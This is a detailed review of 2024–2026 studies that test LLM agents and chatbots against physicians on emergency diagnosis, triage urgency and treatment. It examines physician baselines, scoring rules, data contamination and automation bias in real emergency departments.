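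*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Kather, 2026) used 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from the same Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, a urinary tract infection or pancreatic cancer. Neither MIRA nor the physicians had this list to choose from.

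MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of the patients correctly, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. MIRA did best on appendicitis (98.6%) and pancreatitis (92.3%) and worst on urinary tract infections (77.6%) and pneumonia (72.4%).

Ten physicians, in groups of four and six, worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and the same menu of tests and treatments. The four board-certified specialists scored 78.1%, and the group of six, which included residents, scored lower. Nature Asia's press release for the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), wrongly attributes the 78.1% to six doctors from several specialties, and some news coverage repeated the error.

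| Who did the workup | Correct diagnosis | Share of the recorded blood tests requested |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% | 51.1% |
| Four board-certified specialists | 78.1% | 28.3% |
| Four residents and two specialists | 71.1% | 34.6% |

MIRA's lead over the specialists is about 30 patients, too many to put down to chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that most of the lead came from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. The cardiologist Eric Topol reports in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that MIRA scored 100% on appendicitis and 95.2% on pancreatitis, compared with 88% and 78.6% for the specialists. Those differences account for about 12 of the 30 patients, so the other 18 or so must have had other conditions. Xing could still be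 right, because scans also give fairly clear answers for some of the other conditions, such as pulmonary embolism.

Xing also points out that MIRA ordered almost twice as many blood tests as the specialists, and that the extra information could explain its higher accuracy. That may be partly right, but the mixed group also ordered more blood tests than the specialists and made fewer correct diagnoses, so knowing how to use the results evidently mattered too.

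The simulation encouraged heavy testing because blood tests cost nothing and caused no delay, so a doctor who ordered as sparingly as usual gave up information for no benefit. Kather replied that the hospital had run even more tests on these patients than MIRA requested. This is a weak defence, because the 51.1% figure excludes requests for tests the hospital never ran. Topol reports that MIRA ordered substantially fewer scans than the specialists, which is more reassuring because a needless scan usually costs more and does more harm than a needless blood test.

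### Treatment and admission

MIRA also did better on treatment. It ordered 53.5% of the procedures patients needed, such as the removal of an inflamed appendix, while the specialists ordered 38.3%. Emergency doctors often call a surgeon instead of booking an operation themselves, which may explain some of this gap. Of 468 drugs MIRA prescribed, 99.8% were correct for the patient's condition and safe given their allergies, kidney function and other medicines. For a small share of patients, MIRA still recommended care that departed from best practice.

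Testing the decision to admit was difficult because the hospital had admitted all 574 patients. Kather's group therefore adapted records of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism into 80 more cases, including some patients who could safely go home. MIRA recommended admission for every patient who needed it.

A model can also achieve that by admitting nearly everyone, as GPT-4-turbo did when Williams and colleagues tested it on real emergency notes. Topol notes that MIRA admitted more patients than the physicians did, and suggests this is because it had no financial reason to keep them out. But MIRA may also have been too cautious. The number of unnecessary admissions would help show which explanation is right.

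### The physicians' specialties

The two physicians in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment were internal medicine specialists, not emergency doctors, and such specialists usually take over after the hospital has admitted a patient. Kristen Panthagani, an emergency doctor in training, argues in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that emergency doctors have much more practice at listing possible diagnoses from very little information. Several news outlets had run headlines saying that AI had beaten emergency doctors, though NPR and TechCrunch later changed theirs.

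Panthagani also notes that the internists trailed o1 at the two stages that emergency doctors normally handle, with no clear difference at the stage that internists handle. Familiarity with the setting explains this pattern at least as well as scarce information does, because it also fits o1's continued lead at the second stage. But this explanation rests on the same few patients, and Physician 2 was still nine patients behind o1 at admission, so familiarity can't have been enough for everyone to catch up.

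*Nature*'s reviewers of the MIRA study raised the same objection. The first version included only the mixed group, and one reviewer asked for board-certified emergency physicians. Kather replied that Germany has no such certification. Residents a few years into their training do most of the work in German emergency departments, supervised by specialists in fields such as internal medicine and surgery. The researchers then recruited the four board-certified specialists, who had 7 to 11 years of experience, some of it in emergency departments.

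That is a fair answer for Germany, but it doesn't show how doctors trained specifically in emergency medicine would have done. The extra group also made a considerable difference, since MIRA led the mixed group by about 17 points but the specialists by only 10.

Recruiting physicians from the right specialty doesn't guarantee a fair test. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B with emergency physicians, but the physicians had to read machine translations of records from a foreign hospital. The choice of cases also matters, and probably explains much of why Microsoft's physicians scored so far below Kather's specialists on emergency patients.

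### Working from somebody else's notes

The physicians in Boston worked from the same text as o1 and could not see, examine or question the patients. This was fair in one sense, but it kept them from using some of their most important skills. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, told Narang (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026) that a doctor in the room can hear the hesitation in a patient's voice. Rodman considers LLMs very good at combining information a physician has already gathered and good at interviewing patients, but not good at the rest of the investigation.

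The notes also contain other people's conclusions. According to the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, even the triage record included a "presumptive diagnosis". The emergency doctor's notes explained the decisions made so far, and the admission notes gave an assessment and a plan. If the notes on the 58-year-old with chest pain mention a possible aortic dissection and a CT scan to check for it, any reader can list dissection as a possible diagnosis. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since o1 and the physicians had the same notes, but o1's 72.4% after the emergency doctor's evaluation is partly due to that doctor's work.

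The researchers could also have drawn a better baseline from the notes they already had. The emergency doctors who treated these patients had the right specialty, had examined the patients, and had written down what they suspected. Scoring their diagnoses by the same rule would show how much o1 added to what was already in the record. The comparison would be imperfect because a busy doctor doesn't normally write out five possible diagnoses.

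Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the study but called the first sentence of its press release too optimistic. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he explains that o1 gave second opinions on a diagnosis and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients. In the interview with Narang, Rodman makes a narrower claim than the headlines, saying the study shows that the models' diagnostic ability holds up on real clinical data and not just on tidy vignettes. Whatever the results imply about emergency doctors, they support that claim, because o1 did well on ordinary hospital notes.

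MIRA and the physicians could ask questions, but the patient was an LLM working from a written history. One reviewer called it a "perfect historian", likely to describe symptoms more clearly than a real patient would. Kather replied that the simulated patient saw only the history of the present illness, not the rest of the hospital's notes. The group checked all 933 conversations and found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis too early. In 31, the patient mentioned earlier tests that a real patient might well have known about. Separately, 880 attempts to trick the simulated patient into revealing the diagnosis failed.

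These checks are thorough, but they only rule out the most obvious kind of help. As in a vignette, a doctor had already chosen which details of the history to include. This selection more likely raised all the scores than created MIRA's lead.

Contamination could have helped MIRA. MIMIC-IV is public and its records date from 2008 to 2019, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them, or papers about them, in training. Kather's group acknowledged this possibility in the article after a reviewer raised it. Brodeur and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using private hospital records.

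The physicians may also have had trouble collecting evidence through the simulation. A specialist who checked 90 of the cases with all the initial results available agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time, while the specialists who had to choose their own tests were right 78.1% of the time. Confirming a diagnosis is easier than making one, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the physicians missed many diagnoses because of information they did not request. This could reflect a real weakness in how they work, or the simulation could have been awkward to use. One reviewer suggested asking the physicians how realistic it was, but Kather's group decided that the physicians might no longer remember it accurately.

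### When the right answer is the wrong target

Panthagani's most important objection is that the study scored answers against the eventual diagnosis, although an emergency doctor's first job is to exclude what could kill the patient. Suppose a doctor may list only five causes for the 58-year-old's chest pain and sensibly chooses the five cannot-miss diagnoses. If the man turns out to have pneumonia, that list would be marked wrong, but a list of pneumonia, acid reflux, muscle strain, anxiety and shingles would be marked right, even though it includes nothing that requires an urgent scan of the aorta.

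The choice of patients adds to the problem. The hospital had admitted all 76, so the study left out people who went home without a named disease, and the final diagnosis is an even poorer standard for them.

Kather's group selected its cases even more strictly, keeping only patients whose emergency diagnosis broadly agreed with their discharge diagnosis and whose first-day results could support that diagnosis. One reviewer objected that this removed ambiguous cases. Kather replied that the group had kept patients with vague complaints and had excluded only those whose records lacked the necessary evidence, such as pneumonia patients with no chest image.

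That is a sensible way to ensure every case has a findable answer, but it excludes patients whom the emergency team first admitted with a completely different diagnosis. A second opinion could help these patients most, and a model that settles on the first plausible explanation would probably do worst on their cases.

Scoring rules alone can also create a gap between models and physicians. In an early version of the study, MIRA correctly listed 94.6% of the medicines that patients were taking at home, while the physicians listed 5.1%. Many physicians had written an instruction to continue the home medications, which is normal practice, but the scoring counted this as listing nothing. When Kather's group gave credit for it, the board-certified specialists disagreed with the record on only 11.5% of decisions. Kather then agreed that the task measured how completely someone filled in the record,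 not how well they treated the patient.

### Designing a fair physician baseline

A fair comparison needs more than two or four physicians, and they should be emergency physicians, preferably working in their own language with software they already know. If several doctors work on each case, researchers can tell whether a low score comes from a difficult patient or from one doctor's mistakes. In the MIRA study, only one physician from each group saw any given case. Kather defended this as realistic, since patients don't normally see several emergency doctors for the same complaint.

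It is hard to give doctors and a model equal information. Giving both the same notes prevents the doctors from examining the patient, but it is the better way to compare how they reason from the same facts. Letting the doctors examine the patient gives them evidence the model lacks, but it is closer to the choice a hospital faces, provided the model receives only what staff could realistically have typed in by that point. In either case, researchers should remove colleagues' conclusions from the notes or score those conclusions separately. If the participants order tests, each test should also take time and money, so that doctors don't lose marks for ordering fewer tests when that would be sensible at work.

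The number of cases a study needs depends mainly on how many patients have a dangerous condition. About 16% of the chest-pain visits that Wu and colleagues collected involved one. At that rate, a study of 76 patients would include about 12 dangerous cases. Even if a model caught all 12, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. To reliably distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 10% one, a study would need about 430 dangerous cases for the model and as many for the doctors, or about 2,700 visits each. Giving the model and the doctors the same patients would probably reduce that number, but a few dozen cases would still be far too few.

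Researchers should report dangerous misses separately from overall accuracy, along with unnecessary scans and admissions. Peter Brodeur warns in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) that a model might get the top diagnosis right and still suggest needless tests that could harm the patient. A study can measure that harm only if it includes patients who turned out to have nothing dangerous and went home. The Boston experiment and MIRA's comparison with physicians both left these patients out.

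## Judging how urgently a patient needs care

A model can name the right disease and still tell the patient to wait too long. Urgency depends not only on the diagnosis but also on how quickly the patient could get worse and how much harm a delay would do. A doctor who thinks a heart attack is unlikely may still want the patient in hospital within the hour. At triage, o1 outscored two internists at listing diagnoses, but this doesn't show that it could have ranked those patients correctly by urgency.

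*Under-triage* means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and *over-triage* means rating them as more urgent. According to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, under-triage delays the recognition of life-threatening illness, while over-triage diverts scarce resources to people who need them less and adds to crowding. In the following invented example, three chatbots each advise 1,000 people, 50 of whom need emergency care.

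| Chatbot | Emergencies told to wait (of 50) | Others sent to the emergency department (of 950) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 2 | 98 | 90% |
| C, which tells everyone to wait | 50 | 0 | 95% |

Chatbot B is the least accurate and by far the safest. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. The six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* were right 89% of the time, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have been right in 50% of those cases, but in only 5% of the cases in the example above.

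### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York tested it within days. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 answers. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct urgency on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the 60 versions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

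ChatGPT Health told the patient to wait a day or two in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%) about emergencies with only one correct urgency level. It also recommended more care than necessary for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, usually a routine appointment and never the emergency department.

Those 64 answers came from only four vignettes and two conditions. One was an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, which covered stroke, meningitis, aortic dissection and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), none of ChatGPT Health's 128 answers under-triaged the patient. Across both sets, 17% of its answers did. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often it would miss a real emergency, because both depend on which diseases the researchers chose.

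Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. That fits the results, but it is based on only two conditions.

Some versions added a comment from someone close to the patient, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. In the borderline cases, 13.3% of answers changed when there was a comment, compared with 3.3% when there wasn't. The abstract attributes this increase to family or friends playing down the symptoms, but some comments raised a false alarm instead, and only 21 of the 40 answers that changed, with or without a comment, moved towards less urgent care. Of the 32 that changed after a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The comments had no significant effect in cases with one correct level of urgency. Reassurance from a relative can evidently influence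 the advice, but this experiment gives little evidence that it often made the advice unsafe.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and gave a "misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The prompts did force a choice between four levels. But Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real performance is unlikely to be better, because ordinary users describe their symptoms less completely than these vignettes did.

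### Changing the answer format

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the format. They gave the 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original prompt required a letter as the answer and banned clarifying questions. The researchers also rewrote each case as a patient might describe it, then asked for either a free-text answer or a single letter. The table shows how often the models sent the four emergency patients to the emergency department under each approach.

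| Vignette | ChatGPT Health (of 16) | Newer models, original prompt (of 12) | Patient's wording, free text (of 12) | Patient's wording, one letter (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with blood results | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 3 | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. Some cells give two numbers because the judges disagreed. Overall, the newer models under-triaged 17% of these emergencies with the original prompt, 50% when they answered in free text, and 21% when they answered with a single letter.

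The 50% figure makes the models' performance look worse than it was. In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. The judges scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient had to check or report. This supports OpenAI's argument that a single answer leaves out what would happen next.

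But the format doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. Given the original prompt, the newer models always recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient whose vignette included measurements, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 answers. The comparison is inexact because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette, and ChatGPT Health missed just one of the four emergencies in that version.

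Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make its triage worse. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it used its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 answers with a letter and in all 25 in its own words, while two Claude models correctly recommended it in all 25 either way. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors, but they withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment.

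Nearly every model under-triaged the asthma patient when described only by symptoms, whatever the format. A physician on the replication team doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer, but the Mount Sinai physicians thought it clearly was. Since asthma accounted for most of the original misses, the 51.6% figure depends heavily on who is right.

### How likely an emergency is, and how bad it would be to miss

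A model can under-triage a patient because it fails to detect the danger, or because it detects the danger but requires too much certainty before recommending urgent care. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They reused the Mount Sinai vignettes, asking models for the probability of an emergency in one query and a recommendation in another.

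As with treatment, how likely an emergency must be to justify sending a patient in depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad, the cutoff is a probability of 1/11, or about 9%.

All the models ranked the cases well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the models in the main comparison would give the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. This includes GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it. With no instructions about costs, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to emergency care unnecessarily. In the earlier test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients unnecessarily.

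When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits. They conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against sending people in. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because just lowering the cutoff for sending people in should also have increased unnecessary visits. The instruction probably also brought the model's recommendations closer to its own estimates.

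The near-perfect ranking is again based on asthma and ketoacidosis cases. The score fell to between 88% and 94% when the researchers added the textbook emergencies and counted borderline cases as emergencies. Telling the models how serious each kind of error was didn't always work either. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but less than instructed, and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely adjusted.

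Tests on other conditions have found fewer misses than the Mount Sinai study. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies and that 97% of all errors overstated the urgency. Newer models still miss some dangerous cases. In a test on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

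### When members of the public ask

Researchers wrote the patient descriptions in these tests, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public describe the symptoips themselves in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, also in *Nature Medicine*. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, list the conditions that might be responsible, and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

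When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and about as good at choosing the level of care.

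In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants gave them incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and participants supplied more of it later in only 7 of those. More correct conditions were lost afterwards, when participants left the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. These suggestions were not easy to pick out, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

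Even when given every fact, the models chose the wrong level of care about 44% of the time, so better conversations alone would have left most of the participants' errors in place. In one example, two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants weren't ill, and Bean and colleagues collected these conversations in 2024. Newer models are probably better at judging urgency and asking for missing facts, but they would need testing with real people to show an improvement. Simulated users did better than the participants, and the simulated users' scores were poor predictors of how participants would do.

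### Triage levels from hospital records

In a hospital, a trained person collects the facts. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on records of 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department. Physicians there had rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level triage scale. The models read each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, then gave their own ratings.

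DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 both scored 0.47 for agreement with the physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while GPT-5 Instant scored 0.18. (Claude Sonnet 4's score is 0.47 in the abstract but 0.40 in the results table.) GPT-5 Instant matched the physicians' exact rating almost as often as Gemini did, 40% of the time against 44%. Its score was much lower because its disagreements were larger, and this measure penalises an error of three levels far more than an error of one.

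On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had, but that doesn't make them safe. GPT-5 Instant recommended admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians chose to admit. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at choosing where to send patients, was good at recognising who needed an eye doctor but poor at recognising who belonged in the shock room, which takes the most critical cases. Some of these differences may be due to missing information, since the notes didn't always record what the physicians could see in person.

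Other studies have been more favourable. *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models* (Lansiaux, 2025) compared an LLM-based tool with triage nurses on seven months of records from Lille, France. The tool scored 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the nurses scored 0.30. The gap was much smaller on a measure of how well each separated the triage levels (0.88 against 0.78). The nurses may therefore have told sicker patients from healthier ones reasonably well but drawn the lines between levels in different places.

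In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini read the notes of two children at a time and chose which child was sicker. Across 228,104 visits, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did better when the difference in urgency was larger.

Agreement with staff is an imperfect standard because even trained nurses misclassify a substantial minority of patients. In a Korean study, *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, emergency physicians independently rated 50 of the cases to check the nurses' work. Comparing the models' and nurses' ratings with each patient's later outcome would also help show which was right when they disagreed.

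### Missing knowledge and knowledge not acted on

ChatGPT Health's errors on ketoacidosis don't seem to come from a missing fact, because a model that lacks a fact should make the same mistake nearly every time. When given blood results, it under-triaged the patient in 5 of 16 answers, although other answers to the same case included the warning that even mild ketoacidosis can get worse quickly. It made no such errors when given only the symptoms. Some of the wrong answers described normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring, so the extra information seems to have interfered with its use of a fact it could recall in other answers.

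In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The psychiatric chatbots often identified severe deterioration but chose "within 24 to 48 hours" because the patient had no active suicidal intent. They reported high confidence in all 23 of the emergencies they under-triaged, so a nurse couldn't have used their confidence to spot the mistakes.

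Missing knowledge more plausibly explains the errors on the asthma case that gave only symptoms, because the newer models usually got it wrong in every format. However, the answer key for this case is disputed, so the models' answers may not have been wrong.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for unused knowledge inside three small models. They could use the models' internal activity during the case description to tell almost perfectly whether the case was an emergency. The signal was weaker when the models picked their answer letter.

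Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *Interpretability without actionability*. Qwen 2.5 7B identified only 45% of 144 dangerous cases in its answers, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity separated dangerous from harmless cases with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That score probably overstates how well the model's internal activity distinguishes danger, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would score about 0.83.

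Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the answers by changing the model's internal activity. Their best attempt fixed 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had originally caught. Telling GPT-5-mini how harmful a missed emergency would be seems to have helped more, though GPT-5-mini is a stronger model and was tested on different cases.

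## Testing the models with working doctors and live patients

Most of the tests so far had a model work through stored or invented cases by itself. A hospital is more likely to give the model to a doctor as an adviser, or have it interview patients before the doctor sees them. How much that helps depends on things a stored case can't test, such as whether a busy doctor opens the tool, asks it a useful question and notices when it is wrong. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing the models' successes on fixed cases as "impressive results in narrow evaluations".

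Studies of models in use have measured how well doctors score on written answers, what clinicians do at work, and what happens to patients' health. Most have measured only the scores, which can improve without patients getting better care.

### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it used GPT-4 in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians, 44 in internal medicine and only five in emergency medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same unpublished ones on which o1-preview later did so well. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4.

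The trial's outcome was an answer graded on three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final choice and the next steps. It therefore tested listing causes, weighing evidence and, to a lesser extent, choosing tests.

The median scores were 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The estimated benefit to the physicians was 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

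GPT-4 may have helped the physicians so little, despite its own high score, because they didn't know how to prompt it. The researchers had refined the prompt they used when they tested GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM at most once before. Physicians who used LLMs more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, and the others gained nothing, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that experience made the difference. Goh and colleagues suggested that hospitals could build good prompts into their software. A later randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, applied this idea using a custom version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a case with a clinician.

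Poor prompting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because physicians did benefit from ordinary ChatGPT in a sister trial. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 physicians five cases with open-ended questions about managing the patient. Those with GPT-4 scored 6 to 7 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. This trial also graded the physicians' answers, but it tested a later step of the workup, deciding what to do. Management questions often have several good answers, so a model that suggests extra considerations can raise the score even if the doctor's own plan was reasonable.

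The physicians may also have ignored good advice. All 22 saved transcripts show that the physician used GPT-4. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure why the model's advantage disappeared, so the idea that doctors stuck with their first diagnoses or dismissed correct suggestions is a guess. Researchers could check by counting how often the right diagnosis appeared in the conversation but not in the physician's answer. Bean and colleagues did this with members of the public and found that many correct suggestions didn't make it into the participants' answers.

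The last explanation is that the test suited the model. It gave up to 12 points for findings for and against the three diagnoses, but only 2 for the final diagnosis. This scoring rewards thorough writing, as the Revised-IDEA scale did, and a physician with about nine minutes per case may leave some findings out. The odds of giving an at least partly correct final diagnosis were 1.9 times as high for physicians with GPT-4 as for those without it (plausible range 0.9 to 4.0). GPT-4 may therefore have helped them name the disease more than the total scores suggest. Like other vignettes, the cases also supplied the findings, so GPT-4 did not have to collect them.

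These explanations may all be partly right. GPT-4's lead was measured from three attempts at each of six cases, and could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

### What later trials found

A meta-analysis by Tretow and colleagues pooled 42 studies that compared physicians with and without LLM help. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), it covered research up to June 2026 and found a small improvement in diagnostic accuracy, with a Hedges' g of 0.22 (plausible range 0.18 to 0.27). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. At 0.22, the average physician with an LLM would do better than about 59% of physicians without one.

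Goh and colleagues planned their trial expecting a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. On that scale, a g of 0.22 is a gain of about 3.6 points, which is well within the range compatible with their result. They designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed a gain of this size. The two results are therefore consistent, and it was too strong to conclude from the 2024 trial that GPT-4 didn't help doctors.

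The pooled figure averages results from very different tools. The benefit varied widely with the specialty and the model, and most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings. The figure therefore gives little idea of how much a current model would help a doctor working in an emergency department.

Another 2026 trial, ALLIANCE, tested whether an LLM was more useful than ordinary search. The researchers asked 82 physicians at seven hospitals to diagnose difficult rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with help. One group used Prof. Valmed, a certified LLM-based system, and the other used conventional search tools. The results below come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

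| Help available | Correct first diagnosis, unaided | Correct first diagnosis, with help | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Conventional tools | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Both groups improved by 11 to 12 points, so the physicians with Prof. Valmed were willing to change their answers, but the system didn't lead them to the right diagnosis more often than a search did. Without a comparison group using ordinary resources, the rise from 22.2% to 33.3% would have looked like a benefit specific to the LLM.

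Yesil Science warns that such tools could produce rapid, confident errors. The time saved still seems an advantage, because the faster physicians were about as accurate as the slower ones. In an emergency department, saving two minutes per patient would add up over a shift. But ALLIANCE graded answers to rheumatology cases, where doctors can usually take longer to decide, so it doesn't show that emergency doctors could work twice as fast without missing something dangerous.

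### When the advice is wrong

Doctors can also follow bad advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. The harm it causes depends on how often the machine is wrong and for which patients.

Suppose that doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly alone, 90% when a model gives the right answer, and 50% when it gives a wrong one. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would diagnose 86% of cases correctly (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%). But suppose the same model recognises only 40% of aortic dissections. The doctors would then diagnose 66% of dissections correctly, compared with 75% without it. If a trial reported only overall accuracy, the model would look like a success.

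To estimate the 50% in this example, researchers have to see what doctors do with wrong advice. It is better to plant errors deliberately, so that some doctors get wrong advice on a case and others get correct advice or none, than to wait for a model to make mistakes. Models tend to make them on hard cases, which doctors might have got wrong anyway. Goh and colleagues and the ALLIANCE researchers instead let physicians consult working tools, which is more realistic but can't separate the harm of bad advice from the difficulty of the case. The ALLIANCE researchers flagged over-reliance on the AI and persistent overconfidence. Gains elsewhere must have offset any errors these caused, since the two groups finished with similar accuracy.

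*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested physicians on image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with help from GPT-4, which made frequent errors. The format of GPT-4's explanations affected the physicians' accuracy. A hospital that tests a model's answers and later changes how its software displays them would therefore need to test the software again with doctors.

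Over a longer period, doctors might lose the ability to notice errors at all. שחף (2026), in *בני אדם טועים יותר*, reports this warning from Shahar Shelly, who developed an AI system for the emergency department of Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. Shelly thinks doctors may become less able to reason unaided, and proposes that such systems always leave one step of the decision to the doctor. At Rambam, the more immediate problem was that doctors stopped using the system.

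### An emergency department tool that doctors used less and less

Shelly's system, Shaked, is built on several large language models. It reads the data of every patient in the department and suggests possible diagnoses and treatments. A four-week study in *Nature Medicine* followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had Shaked. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results.

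Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But doctors' use of Shaked fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within a shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour at work.

Because that reduction compounds, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and 10% after eight.

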